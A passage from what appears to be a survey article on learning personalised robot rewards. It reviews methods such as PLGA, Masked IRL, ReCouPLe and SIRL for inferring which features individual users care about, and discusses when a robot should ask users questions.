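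This reverses the roles in DFA. The person makes the edit, so the software doesn't need to search exhaustively, and C can move the laptop even if it has never affected the policy's behavior. C still needs an editable scene, and the robot still needs a list of attributes such as "open" or "fragile". The evidence is also preliminary, because Ngui and colleagues made all the edits themselves and don't yet know how other people would use the method.

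The software can also choose the scene and leave the user to compare. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, keep a probability distribution over the user's reward weights w. The software arranges the objects, and picks two routes through them, so that the answer should reduce the uncertainty about w as much as possible:

$$\max \; H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\left[H(w \mid \text{answer})\right].$$

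H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To find good pairs, the software draws several sets of weights from the distribution and plans the best route for each. If it's unclear whether C cares about the laptop or the phone, the software can place the two objects so that one route passes over the laptop and the other over the phone.

In a study, 25 people answered six such questions per task. On a tabletop task, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with randomly arranged scenes and 0.51 with a fixed scene, although the difference between CRED and random scenes was not significant. On a delivery task, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38, and CRED's advantage over both alternatives was significant. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. Arranging scenes at random is domain randomization used to find good questions rather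 than to create an invariance, and it had higher medians than a fixed scene on both tasks.

### Telling people where to look

A robot may be able to tell from the demonstrations which factor to ask about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, observe that people control some features carefully and let others vary. If C keeps the mug upright in every demonstration but passes the laptop at very different distances, either C doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the mug. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

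Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The robot either named the feature that needed work, demonstrated its current behaviour, or just asked for more demonstrations. Learned rewards improved only when it named the feature. After watching the robot, people often misidentified the feature, much as participants in the DFA pilot failed to pick out the right factors unaided. The advantage of naming the feature depended partly on how the researchers processed the data. When the robot had named a feature, they gave the new demonstrations extra weight on that feature, and when they did this in every condition, the differences were no longer significant. Five participants preferred having the feature named, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

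The experimenters had told everyone to care about all four features, so nobody could answer that a feature didn't matter. Merker and colleagues suggest that a later version could first ask whether a feature matters and only then request demonstrations. This is the important question for personal invariances, and a "no" would also save the user some work.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), the robot asks for comparisons instead of demonstrations. It keeps what it has learned about the features that the user demonstrated well, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model considers irrelevant have weights near zero. It then shows the user two routes that differ in a neglected feature and tells them to focus on that feature. In simulation, starting from these revised estimates improved on standard methods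 by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, both the revised estimates and telling users which feature to focus on helped. The robot assumes that users follow this instruction completely, so if it asks about distance to a person and the user picks a route because it avoids the laptop, the robot will attribute the choice to distance.

### Letting people answer for themselves

Experimenters assign goals because they need a correct answer to score a method, but market researchers are used to working without one. Conjoint analysis, which includes choice surveys like the one on monitoring Parkinson's disease, estimates how much each attribute contributed to people's choices. In *From Prompts to Preferences*, Brauner (2026) built a tool that uses an image generator to picture each combination of attributes, and tried it on 55 people in the UK, who each made eight choices between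 drawings of care robots according to their own taste.

The result is a weight for each attribute instead of a yes or no. An attribute's importance is the gap in preference between its most and least popular values, divided by the sum of these gaps across all attributes. Size accounted for 41.0%, how the robot moves for 28.5%, and the room and the robot's style for about 15% each. People liked wheels and legs almost equally and disliked tracks, so an average user would mind little if wheels were swapped for legs, but would mind more if either were swapped for tracks.

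These are averages over 55 people, though, so the 15% for style could mean that everyone cares a little or that people with opposite tastes cancel out. Eight choices per person are too few to tell which, because four attributes with three values each require eight estimates. The researcher also has to choose the attributes in advance, and Brauner warns against leaving that to a language model. Everyone sees the same drawing for a given combination, so if the generator gives the large robot an unfriendly face, the analysis will attribute any dislike of the face to the robot's size.

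## Inferring what matters from a user's behaviour and words

Users may not want to spend time answering several questions before a robot puts a mug on the table. They already supply much of the evidence about what matters to them in other ways. They demonstrate tasks, give instructions, say why they liked one result better than another, and grab the robot's arm when it does something wrong. Language models make this evidence easier to use because their training text contains a lot about what people care about. If told that someone steered a mug around a laptop, a language model will probably suggest that the person is worried about spills. That is a good guess about people in general, but it may be wrong for this user.

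### A change that the instruction doesn't explain

Suppose user C says "put a mug on the table" on two days. On the first day, C steers the robot arm around a laptop that is in the way. On the second, C steers it straight over a magazine in the same place. The instruction was the same both times, so the change of route must come from something C didn't say.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, built a method called PLGA around such pairs. It extends language-guided abstraction (LGA), in which software lists the objects and colours in the camera image and a language model picks the items that matter for the instruction. The policy then receives a relevance mask that marks the pixels of those items. For C's request, LGA would probably keep the mug and the table and drop the laptop, in which case the policy could not learn to avoid the laptop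 however much it was trained.

PLGA first searches for evidence of an unstated preference. It looks for two demonstrations τ and τ′ that start from scenes s and s′, share the instruction ℓ, and satisfy

$$\lVert \tau - \tau' \rVert^2 > \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad f(s, \ell) = f(s', \ell),$$

where f is the mask that LGA produces. The first condition means that the person moved differently, and the second means that the instruction gives no reason for it. In the simulations, a κ of 0.2 worked well.

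The software then sends GPT-4 a list of what the two scenes have in common and a list of what appears in only one of them. It adds that the user moved differently, and asks for likely preferences with confidence scores that sum to one. For C, the reply might be "avoid electronics" (0.80), "avoid fragile things" (0.15) and "avoid tall things" (0.05). The entropy of the scores,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

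is low when one guess has nearly all the probability and high when several guesses are about equally likely. If H is below 1.0, the software adopts the top guess. Otherwise it asks the user to describe the preference. In both cases GPT-4 receives the instruction again together with the preference, and decides for each type of object and each colour whether it matters. The policy trains on the new masks.

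A preference stated in words covers more cases than the demonstrations did. "Avoid electronics" also applies to a phone or a tablet, although C only steered around a laptop. If C meant all electronics, the statement spares C several more demonstrations.

However, GPT-4 receives very little information about the behaviour. It is told that the movement changed but not how, so a detour around the laptop and a slow, high pass above it lead to the same query. The lists of differences also leave out objects' positions. Suppose user A takes a blue mug from the left in one scene and from the right in another, with a red mug in the other position each time. These two demonstrations are strong evidence that A cares about colour, but both scenes contain a blue mug and a red mug, so the list of differences is empty.

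Peng and colleagues tested PLGA on a simulated arm in nine scenarios. These covered three tasks (picking up an object, placing one and sweeping one into another), each with three unstated preferences, such as choosing ripe tomatoes, placing things on stable surfaces or avoiding a hot stove. A program supplied 20 demonstrations per scenario, half with the relevant feature present and half without it. PLGA tended to succeed more often than LGA or ordinary behaviour cloning, but the gain was significant in only four scenarios. With five test scenes per policy, the experiment could easily have missed real gains in the other five scenarios. A bigger limitation is that the researchers assumed a generic preference in every scenario, such as a general wish to avoid hot objects, so the results show how well PLGA works for a user who wants what most people want.

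In the study of personal preferences, 12 people received background stories, such as having guests for dinner, and described what they wanted in words. They also edited a list of relevant features by hand, and found describing significantly less effortful and frustrating than editing. Policies trained on their descriptions outperformed those trained on GPT-4's best guess or on LGA's masks. This comparison treated the hand-edited lists as correct, which is questionable because people in the DFA pilot who picked relevant factors from a list did no better than chance.

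GPT-4's scores had higher entropy on the personal tasks than on the nine generic ones (p = 0.005), and the researchers based the threshold of 1.0 on this result. The threshold therefore separates tasks such as "pick up my favourite food", where anyone would realise they need to ask, from tasks where most people agree. The researchers didn't test whether it detects a user who disagrees with most people.

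In trials with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, an operator steered the robot around a drill on the floor but let it walk straight ahead when the obstacle was a shirt. The robot later avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in its training. Peng and colleagues report that the robot completed its tasks consistently, but they don't give a success rate. They attribute most failures to software that detected an object but described it badly.

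### Turning an instruction into a mask

PLGA produces a mask and trains a policy on the unmasked part of the input. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a mask to train a reward model but leaves the model's input intact.

Their robot arm delivers a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the state s, including the position and rotation of the gripper and the positions of the laptop and the person. A single network predicts the reward r_θ(s | ℓ) for every user, where ℓ is the instruction. It learns by inverse reinforcement learning (the IRL in the name), which assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate a movement τ the more total reward it earns:

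$$p(\tau \mid \ell) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s \in \tau} r_\theta(s \mid \ell)\Big).$$

Many reward functions can fit a small number of demonstrations. If a user demonstrates carrying a mug along a path that curves away from a laptop, the path may also happen to pass close to a person, and the network may learn that the user wants the mug near people. The instruction "stay away from the laptop" should rule this out, but a network that only receives the sentence as an extra input has to learn from data which features the sentence makes irrelevant.

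Hwang and colleagues have GPT-4o state it directly. For each demonstration and instruction, the language model returns a relevance mask m over the nineteen numbers. For the laptop instruction, an accurate mask has ones for the three coordinates of the gripper and the three of the laptop, and zeros for the other thirteen numbers. Training then adds a *masking loss*:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s \in \tau} \sum_{j=1}^{19} \left(1 - m^{(j)}\right) \left| r_\theta(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r_\theta(s \mid \ell) \right|\right].$$

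Here s^(j) is the state with random noise added only to its jth number. The full objective is L_IRL + λL_mask, where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations and λ sets the weight of the masking loss.

Suppose the software adds noise to the person's position, which is irrelevant to the laptop instruction, and the reward moves from 1.2 to 0.9. The masking loss for that state grows by |0.9 − 1.2| = 0.3, which adds 0.3λ to the objective. If the noise had moved the laptop instead, the factor 1 − m would be zero, and so would the term. Training therefore discourages the reward from depending on the person's position but still lets it depend on the laptop's.

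This resembles data augmentation, except that the list of things to ignore comes with each instruction. The same network can be invariant to the person's position for one user and sensitive to it for another.

The simulated users in the experiments cared about up to five features: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature could attract, repel or be irrelevant, which gives 3^5 − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case where nothing matters. A mask doesn't distinguish attraction from repulsion, so there are only 2^5 − 1 = 31 masks. "Stay close to the laptop" and "stay away from the laptop" have the same mask but opposite rewards, so the network has to learn the direction from the wording and the demonstrations.

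Even so, a network that received the instruction without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as one with a mask to predict preferences about equally well.

### When the mask is wrong

A simpler way to use a mask is to multiply the state by it, which sets every number marked irrelevant to zero. This also beat the network without a mask when the masks were perfect, but it did badly with masks from GPT-4o, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The masking loss remained useful with GPT-4o's masks.

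Suppose GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant. With hard deletion, user C's detours have no effect, just as user A's answers have none once an encoder has erased mug colour. With the masking loss, the laptop's position is still in the input, so the network can use it but incurs a penalty for doing so. If detours around the laptop are a large enough part of C's demonstrations, using the position lowers L_IRL by more than it raises λL_mask, so the network learns to use it despite the wrong mask. The same network has also learned how to use distance to the laptop from other users' instructions, which had correct masks. This protection depends on λ, because a very large λ would make the soft mask behave much like the hard one.

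Masks get worse when users leave things out of their instructions, as people normally do. A user may say "stay away" without naming anything, or just "table". Hwang and colleagues give GPT-5 the instruction, the user's demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask it for a fuller instruction that explains the difference between the paths. If the demonstration bends away from the laptop, "stay away" becomes "stay away from the laptop". GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

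They then measured the quality of GPT-4o's masks. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that really are, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask marks, and F1 combines the two:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

A mask with low precision misses some invariances, while one with low recall imposes wrong ones, so precision and recall are worth considering separately. With clear instructions, the masks kept everything relevant and some things that didn't matter. Clarification improved precision considerably but not recall, which fell slightly, within the margin of error. F1 rose by 0.11, even though the error that does more harm to users, hiding something relevant, was about as common as before.

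With clarified instructions, the masking loss gave a win rate 21.4% higher than that of a network with ambiguous instructions and no masks. The win rate is how often the learned reward scores the better of two movements higher. The gain is slightly inflated because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

Two experts also gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, guiding it by hand according to 50 given preferences. Regret is how much true reward the robot loses by choosing the movement that its learned reward ranks first. Compared with the network without masks, regret was 59.4% lower with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with masks from GPT-4o, so the method kept most of its benefit despite the language model's mistakes.

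Each mask applies to a whole demonstration, so it can't represent that the laptop matters only when the mug is full.

### A reason as a direction

People can also say why they chose something. The method in the previous section swaps every feature a person didn't mention, so it needs a list of features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that works without such a list.

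In one example, somebody wants a robot to pick up a box big enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A reward model can predict every answer from colour alone, so if it later compares a large blue box with a small red one, it may rate the small red one higher. Adding the words "because it's larger" could prevent this error, since the comparisons alone don't show whether size or colour matters to the person.

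ReCouPLe uses a language encoder, which it doesn't retrain, to turn the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A second encoder, which it does train, turns a recording τ into a vector φ(τ), and the reward is the inner product φ(τ)ᵀθ. The method splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\varphi_\parallel = \frac{\varphi^\top \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\, \psi, \qquad \varphi_\perp = \varphi - \varphi_\parallel.$$

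The reward splits in the same way, into r_∥ = φ_∥ᵀθ and r_⊥ = φ_⊥ᵀθ. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to r_∥ alone, so that the stated reason has to explain the choice. The stricter of two versions also penalises the squared difference in r_⊥ between the two recordings. A further term keeps r_∥ from accounting for the whole reward.

Suppose the large red box currently has r_∥ = 1.0 and r_⊥ = 0.8, and the small blue box has r_∥ = 0.2 and r_⊥ = 0.1. An ordinary reward model would use the total gap of 1.5, regardless of which component it came from. ReCouPLe uses only the gap of 0.8 along the reason to explain the preference, and adds a penalty of 0.7² = 0.49 for the remaining gap. Training widens the first gap and closes the second, which could otherwise include a preference for red.

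This helps tell users apart. One person may pick the large red box because it is large and another because it is red, giving identical comparisons for different reasons. Trained separately on each person's answers, the method should learn two rewards that disagree about the large blue box. It can't do this from pooled answers, because the reward takes only the recording and the task description as input. The two people's reasons would give the same encoder conflicting training signals.

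The main experiments used a simulated arm and two cubes, and the correct choice was always the larger cube. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it. The test swapped the colours. These are the shares of test pairs in which the learned reward scored the correct recording higher:

| Training | Picking | Placing |
| --- | --- | --- |
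| One task, no reasons | 0.540 | 0.830 |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| Both tasks, reasons as an extra loss | 0.620 | 0.800 |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe (strict version) | 0.820 | 0.940 |

Rewarding the model for fitting the reason made almost no difference, because the model could fit the reason and still use colour. The improvement came from requiring everything else to be equal. Removing that requirement lowered average accuracy on the swapped tests from 0.872 to 0.726. People wouldn't need to explain every choice, since accuracy on picking was still 0.783 with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons.

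The problem was worse with camera images, where colour is easy to detect. A model trained on picking without reasons scored 0.167 after the swap, far below chance, so it was mostly choosing by colour. ReCouPLe scored 0.707 after training on two tasks and 0.960 after training on four.

Here the stated reason was always true and complete, but real people's stated reasons often aren't. If someone mentions a mug's colour but not its chipped rim, the strict version learns to ignore chips, as the swapping method does. The looser version requires only that the stated reason explain more of the choice than everything else does. In another simulation, preferred recordings had a distinctive background colour and the stated reasons varied. With the backgrounds swapped, the looser version scored 0.793 on one task and 0.900 on another, the strict version scored 0.713 and 0.760, and an ordinary reward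 model scored 0.233 and 0.113.

There is a less obvious condition in the algebra. Substituting φ_∥ into the reward gives

$$r_\parallel = \frac{(\varphi^\top \psi)(\psi^\top \theta)}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2},$$

so a reason can affect the reward only if its vector overlaps with that of the task description. The overlap was surely large in the cube experiments, where the reason was "the cube is larger" and the task description also mentioned the larger cube. It may be much smaller for "put a mug on the table" and "it belonged to my grandmother". All the reasons in these experiments came from programs, so it is unknown how well the method copes with what people would actually say.

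### Stepping in

Some users won't explain or demonstrate what they want until the robot does something wrong. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2025) present a method for learning from users at that point. When a user intervenes, the robot learns a feature that describes the failure and uses it to correct its policy. In a study with 48 participants and household tasks, the robot performed better with this method than a baseline without such features, and participants also gave it better ratings for workload, usability and trust.

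An intervention can expose a wrongly imposed invariance that nobody thought to ask about. If the robot ignores the laptop and moves its arm over it, C will grab the arm, even if nobody had listed the laptop as a factor. But C has to be watching, and can only intervene once the robot has begun to make the mistake.

### Confidently wrong about an unusual user

User G also steers the arm around the laptop, but only because G is watching a film on it and doesn't want the arm to block the screen. The demonstrations look like C's, and a language model will probably output "avoid electronics" for both. G's robot will then take pointless detours around a phone, and may still swing between G and the screen at a distance that is safe for the laptop.

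PLGA asks the user when the entropy of the guesses is at least 1.0. These are the entropies for three sets of scores:

| Scores | Entropy (natural logarithm) | Entropy (base 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.09 | 1.57 |

Suppose that 95% of people who steer around a laptop want to protect it and 5% want a clear view. A language model that assigned exactly these probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but the software would never ask anyone and would be wrong about every user who, like G, wants a clear view. Better calibration can't fix this, because the probabilities are already correct for the population. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across the guesses, and here most of it is on a preference G doesn't have. With natural logarithms, an entropy threshold of 1.0 wouldn't trigger a question even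 if the two guesses were equally likely.

The prior these methods rely on can be wrong. Peng and colleagues note in their paper on PLGA that internet text is biased and doesn't represent people's preferences globally. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a method in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* that has a language model propose missing features and then fits their weights to demonstrations. They say it works only when the language model's prior agrees with the behaviour the user wants.

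*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in chatbots, using long generated conversations for 1,000 fictional users. The users revealed their preferences only in passing, for example in an email they wanted the chatbot to polish. OpenAI models, including versions of GPT-5, then had to answer in a way that suited the user. They succeeded 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a stereotype of the user, 41.6% when it was neutral, and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. Even good inference would produce some of this gap, because weak hints should count for less when they point to something unlikely. Newer models may interpret the hints better, but for the same reason they would still do worst on unusual users whenever the hints are weak.

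How much this matters depends on what the language model has to infer. PLGA is the most exposed, because the model supplies the preference. In *Masked IRL*, the model mostly has to interpret an instruction. Many of the 242 preferences were odd, such as keeping the coffee close to the laptop, but a user who states such a preference plainly gets a suitable mask, because the model only has to identify which objects the sentence is about. The problem recurs when the user says only "stay away" and the model has to infer the rest. ReCouPLe uses a language model only to encode the user's own reason, not to predict which reasons are likely.

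### When asking is worth it

A system that tries to please users on average may have good reason not to ask them what they prefer. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) analysed this with a simple model in *When to Ask a Question*. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, though individuals may deviate from their group. The system can ask about some preferences and must guess the rest. In the model, being asked a question is as bad for the user as a wrong guess.

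Suppose each user has three preferences, 90% of users belong to a majority group, and nobody deviates from their group's tastes. If the system asks nothing and always guesses the majority's tastes, majority users score 3 and minority users score 0, for an average of 2.7. One question would reveal the user's group and make every guess correct, but everyone would then score 2. The best policy on average is therefore to ask nothing, even though it gets every preference wrong for one user in ten. Asking raises the average score only when more than ten preferences depend on the answer.

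Park and colleagues also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, and penalised each question 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average score. As the researchers gave more weight to the worst-served users, the best number rose to nine and then ten. The right number of questions therefore depends on how much the designer cares about unusual users, which no measure of the language model's uncertainty can determine.

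A better rule than an entropy threshold would at least include the stakes. Let p be the probability of the top guess, h the harm of acting on a wrong one and c the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

$$(1 - p)\,h > c.$$

If the robot is 95% sure it is right (p = 0.95), it should ask whenever a mistake would be more than 20 times as bad as a question. Spilling coffee into a laptop would certainly be that bad, but blocking the view of a film probably wouldn't be.

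Personalisation should work better when separate software decides when to ask the user, and the language model only writes the wording, than when the model does both. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, on simulated conversations in which it became unclear whether an earlier preference still held. The models mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of replies and mainly asked the user in 18%. People who judged such conversations preferred a reply that just acted on the old preference only 8.5% of the time. The models picked a suitable reply from four options 82.4% of the time but wrote one only 36.9% of the time. When the researchers specified which strategy to use, the models followed it on 95% of turns.

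Questions have another drawback, which none of these formulas includes. In an experiment with 180 people, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) found that clarifying questions from a chatbot made people more satisfied. But people also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept an error about something the chatbot had asked about than an error about something else. If this carries over to robots, asking C about the laptop could make C less likely to watch the arm near it, and so less likely to step in.

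### Starting from the user's own record

Another option is to start with the user's past behaviour and use a language model only when that isn't enough. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) does this for tidying rooms. A small model learns from five earlier arrangements by one user in one room. If its two best options for an object are nearly tied, the software queries a language model.

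They tested it on simulated users with consistent but often unusual habits, such as keeping everything within low reach or leaving most things out of the room. The small model alone scored 0.38, a language model given the same history scored 0.25, and the two together scored 0.39. The small model was much better at predicting which objects the user would leave out (0.56 against 0.22) but worse at placing the others (0.17 against 0.30). Five arrangements seem to be enough to learn what a person excludes, while general knowledge about households still helps with placing the rest. A language model generated these users too, so their habits may be more regular than real people's. On an earlier benchmark with 72 users, the small model and the language model both scored 0.59.

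A language model's guess is also less dangerous if the robot treats it as a starting point and keeps checking it against what the user does. Suppose the guess for G begins at 95% for "avoid electronics" and 5% for "keep the view clear". G then steers the arm straight over a phone, a movement with probability 0.1 under the first preference and 0.9 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the first preference fall from 19:1 to about 2:1. A second such demonstration lowers its probability to 19%, so two ordinary deliveries would be enough to correct a guess that the entropy threshold had let through.

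PLGA doesn't do this, since it chooses a preference once and can't revise it after further demonstrations. Updating also works only if the right preference is on the list. If the language model never lists a clear view of the screen as a possible preference, that preference starts with zero probability and no evidence can raise it. The software should reserve some probability for "something else", and ask G an open question when the listed preferences keep failing to predict where the arm goes.

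## Sharing features across users while keeping their weights personal

Once a robot has learned that user A cares about colour and user C about the route, it needs somewhere to store the difference. A common compromise between one network per customer and one network for all of them splits the reward model into a shared part and a personal part:

$$R_u(x) = w_u \cdot \varphi(x) = \sum_t w_{ut}\,\varphi_t(x).$$

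All users share an encoder φ, which turns a situation x into features, and each user u has their own weights w_u. The encoder keeps every factor that at least one user cares about, and each user's weights cancel the factors that user ignores. Weights can't recover a factor that the encoder has erased, so the encoder should err toward keeping too many.

The encoder still loses invariances as users are added, but this harms each user less because their personal weights can provide the missing ones.

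### The same dimensions, weighted differently

Psychologists worked out this design around 1970, while studying how people judge the similarity of things such as sounds or countries. Willem Heiser describes the history in a 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society. Researchers had usually averaged many people's judgments and treated the differences as random variation. Doug Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang instead assumed that people share a set of dimensions but differ in how much weight they give each one. C. B. Horan had proposed this model first, in a paper published posthumously in 1969, but Carroll and Chang's 1970 paper made it famous as INDSCAL.

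In INDSCAL, the distance between items j and k for user u is

$$d_u(j,k) = \sqrt{\sum_t w_{ut}\,(x_{jt} - x_{kt})^2},$$

where x_jt is the position of item j on dimension t, and w_ut is the weight of that dimension for u. A weight of zero means that u ignores the dimension. Carroll and Chang estimated the positions and weights in turns, holding some fixed while solving for the others by linear regression, until the values settled.

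Take three deliveries. In delivery 1, the robot carries a blue mug over the laptop. Delivery 2 follows the same route with a red mug, and delivery 3 takes the blue mug around the laptop. If a change of colour or route counts as one unit, the distances are:

| User | Weights (colour, route) | Delivery 1 to 2 | Delivery 1 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
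| Average of the two | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The average user in the last row doesn't match any of the actual users. A sees no difference between deliveries 1 and 3, and C sees none between 1 and 2, but the average user sees both differences equally.

These weights show that colour matters to A but not which colour A wants. Someone who insists on red has the same weights as A. Similarity judgments can therefore help build the shared encoder, but the robot also needs A's preferences to choose which mug to bring.

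INDSCAL has another advantage that the reward formula above lacks. Its weights stretch or shrink particular axes, so the data normally determine where the axes lie. A linear reward leaves them open, because for any invertible matrix M,

$$w_u \cdot \varphi(x) = (M^{-\top} w_u) \cdot (M\varphi(x)).$$

Two encoders can thus support the same rewards even if one has a separate feature for colour and the other mixes colour and route in every feature. With the second encoder, a user who ignores colour may have no zero weights. The user's reward is invariant to a change from red to blue if w_u · (φ(x_red) − φ(x_blue)) = 0, so a designer should test for invariance with counterfactual examples instead of looking for zero weights in the profile.

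### Learning a new user's weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn both the shared features and each person's weights from ordinary comparisons. Each comparison must have an anonymous rater label so that training can fit separate weights for each person. For a new user, they freeze the features and learn only the weights. The new user's preferences need not match those of any earlier rater, as long as some combination of the shared features describes them.

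Once the features are fixed, learning each user's weights is easy. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) treats it as logistic regression, which has no false optima where training could get stuck, and chooses comparisons whose outcome is still uncertain given what the weights might be. *FaST* (2025) uses a frozen reward model for each feature and learns only the weights for each user. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) applies the same linear form to robot behaviour.

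The number of people who help to train the shared part matters more than the number of answers each one gives. For a fixed model, let L_S be the average loss on the training data and L_D the average loss over the whole population, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With m raters who each answer n questions, Barreto and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|L_D - L_S| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

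V_within is how much the loss varies from question to question for one person, and V_between is how much people's average losses differ. Asking each person more questions reduces only V_within's contribution to the bound. If V_within is 0.04 and V_between is 0.01, a thousand answers from ten people give a bound of 0.27 at 95% confidence, while one answer from each of a thousand people gives 0.02.

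This formula describes how closely the training loss matches the true loss, and by that measure one answer per person is always the best use of a fixed budget. It does not describe how low either loss can get. A designer can learn very little about a person's weights from a single answer, so finding good features for personal use requires many people and at least several answers from each. Barreto and colleagues also show that when users agree, the extra flexibility brings no benefit and may require more data.

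### Asking people what looks similar

A designer can also train the encoder without preferences. Kim and colleagues trained the encoder in PREC to predict how a robot's state would change after each action, which kept noisy preference labels out of this stage. This approach suits walking robots, where users care about movement. But a mug's colour never changes during a delivery and doesn't affect the arm, so nothing in this training would make the encoder represent it.

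*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) asks people to watch three robot movements and pick the two most similar. If somebody pairs two movements that look different but both stay low over the table and far from the laptop, the encoder should learn that height and distance to the laptop matter more than whatever made them look different.

Let movements 1 and 2 be the chosen pair and 3 the one left out, and let d be the squared distance between their features. The *triplet loss* is

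$$L = \max(d_{12} - d_{13} + m,\, 0) + \max(d_{12} - d_{23} + m,\, 0).$$

The loss reaches zero when the chosen pair are closer to each other than either is to the third movement, by at least a margin m (here a distance, not a number of raters). Ordinary contrastive learning uses a similar loss, but an engineer determines what counts as alike by listing alterations.

Bobu and colleagues first tested this with simulated users who cared about four features. They used two robots, one that moved on a small grid and an arm whose movements were each described by 2,037 input numbers. They compared SIRL with an encoder that learned to reconstruct its input, encoders trained on the preferences of one or more simulated users, and an encoder with random weights. With 1,000 similarity questions, SIRL's features predicted the four true features best, and rewards built on them were the most accurate for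 20 new preferences. For the arm, 100 questions were not enough to get these results.

Surprisingly, random features often worked better than features trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training can pick up factors that correlate with the training users' choices, and that starting with the wrong bias is worse than starting with none. Preference training also doesn't push the encoder to keep information the person ignores, whereas a random encoder mixes its inputs without favouring the ones any particular user cares about. However, the methods other than SIRL worked better when later training could adjust the encoder, so the result doesn't mean that frozen random features are good enough.

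In a smaller study with people, Bobu and colleagues asked ten participants, most with a technical background, 100 similarity questions each about a simulated arm and trained one encoder on all the answers. Only two features mattered, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. Each participant then received a scenario with a preference, such as keeping the arm high because there was smoke in the kitchen, and made 100 comparisons based on that preference.

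SIRL's features predicted the two true features about twice as well as random features did (p < 0.0001). Rewards built on SIRL's features also predicted participants' choices better (F(1,18) = 6.02, p = 0.025). The advantage remained when the encoder had learned only from the other nine people (F(1,18) = 4.75, p = 0.043). This last result is the most useful for a manufacturer because it suggests that new customers could benefit from similarity questions other people have answered.

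The evidence is still modest. The gain was much smaller than in simulation, and the experimenters had explained both features and assigned the preferences, so participants didn't have to discover what they cared about. Some participants also found it hard to trade off the two features when one pair of movements matched in height and another in distance to the laptop. Their answers may then have depended on which feature seemed more important, which is close to a preference.

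### When a majority decides what is similar

Users A and C would have the same difficulty with the three deliveries above, but A would pair deliveries 1 and 3, which share a colour, while C would pair 1 and 2, which share a route. SIRL fits one distance to everyone's answers, so it has to reconcile differences like this one.

To see what happens, keep delivery 1 as a fixed reference and use only the first term of the loss. Let q be the fraction of users who call 1 and 2 more similar, and let x = d₁₂ − d₁₃. The expected loss is

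$$q\max(m + x, 0) + (1-q)\max(m - x, 0) = m + x(2q - 1) \quad \text{for } -m \le x \le m.$$

If q is above one half, the loss falls as x decreases to −m, where it is smallest. Below −m, the loss rises because of the minority's answers. A majority of 51% therefore gets the full margin, just as a majority of 90% does. With pooled pairwise preferences, a Bradley–Terry model would at least reflect the size of the majority, with a score difference of about 0.04 for 51% and 2.2 for 90%. If the split is exactly even, every x from −m to m minimizes the loss.

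Deliveries 1 and 2 differ only in colour, and 1 and 3 only in route. So at x = −m, the encoder treats a change of route as larger than a change of colour by the margin m. This ranks colour below route for everyone, including A, but it doesn't require the encoder to erase colour. The loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, so a colour distance of 0 and a route distance of m give the same loss as 5 and 5 + m.

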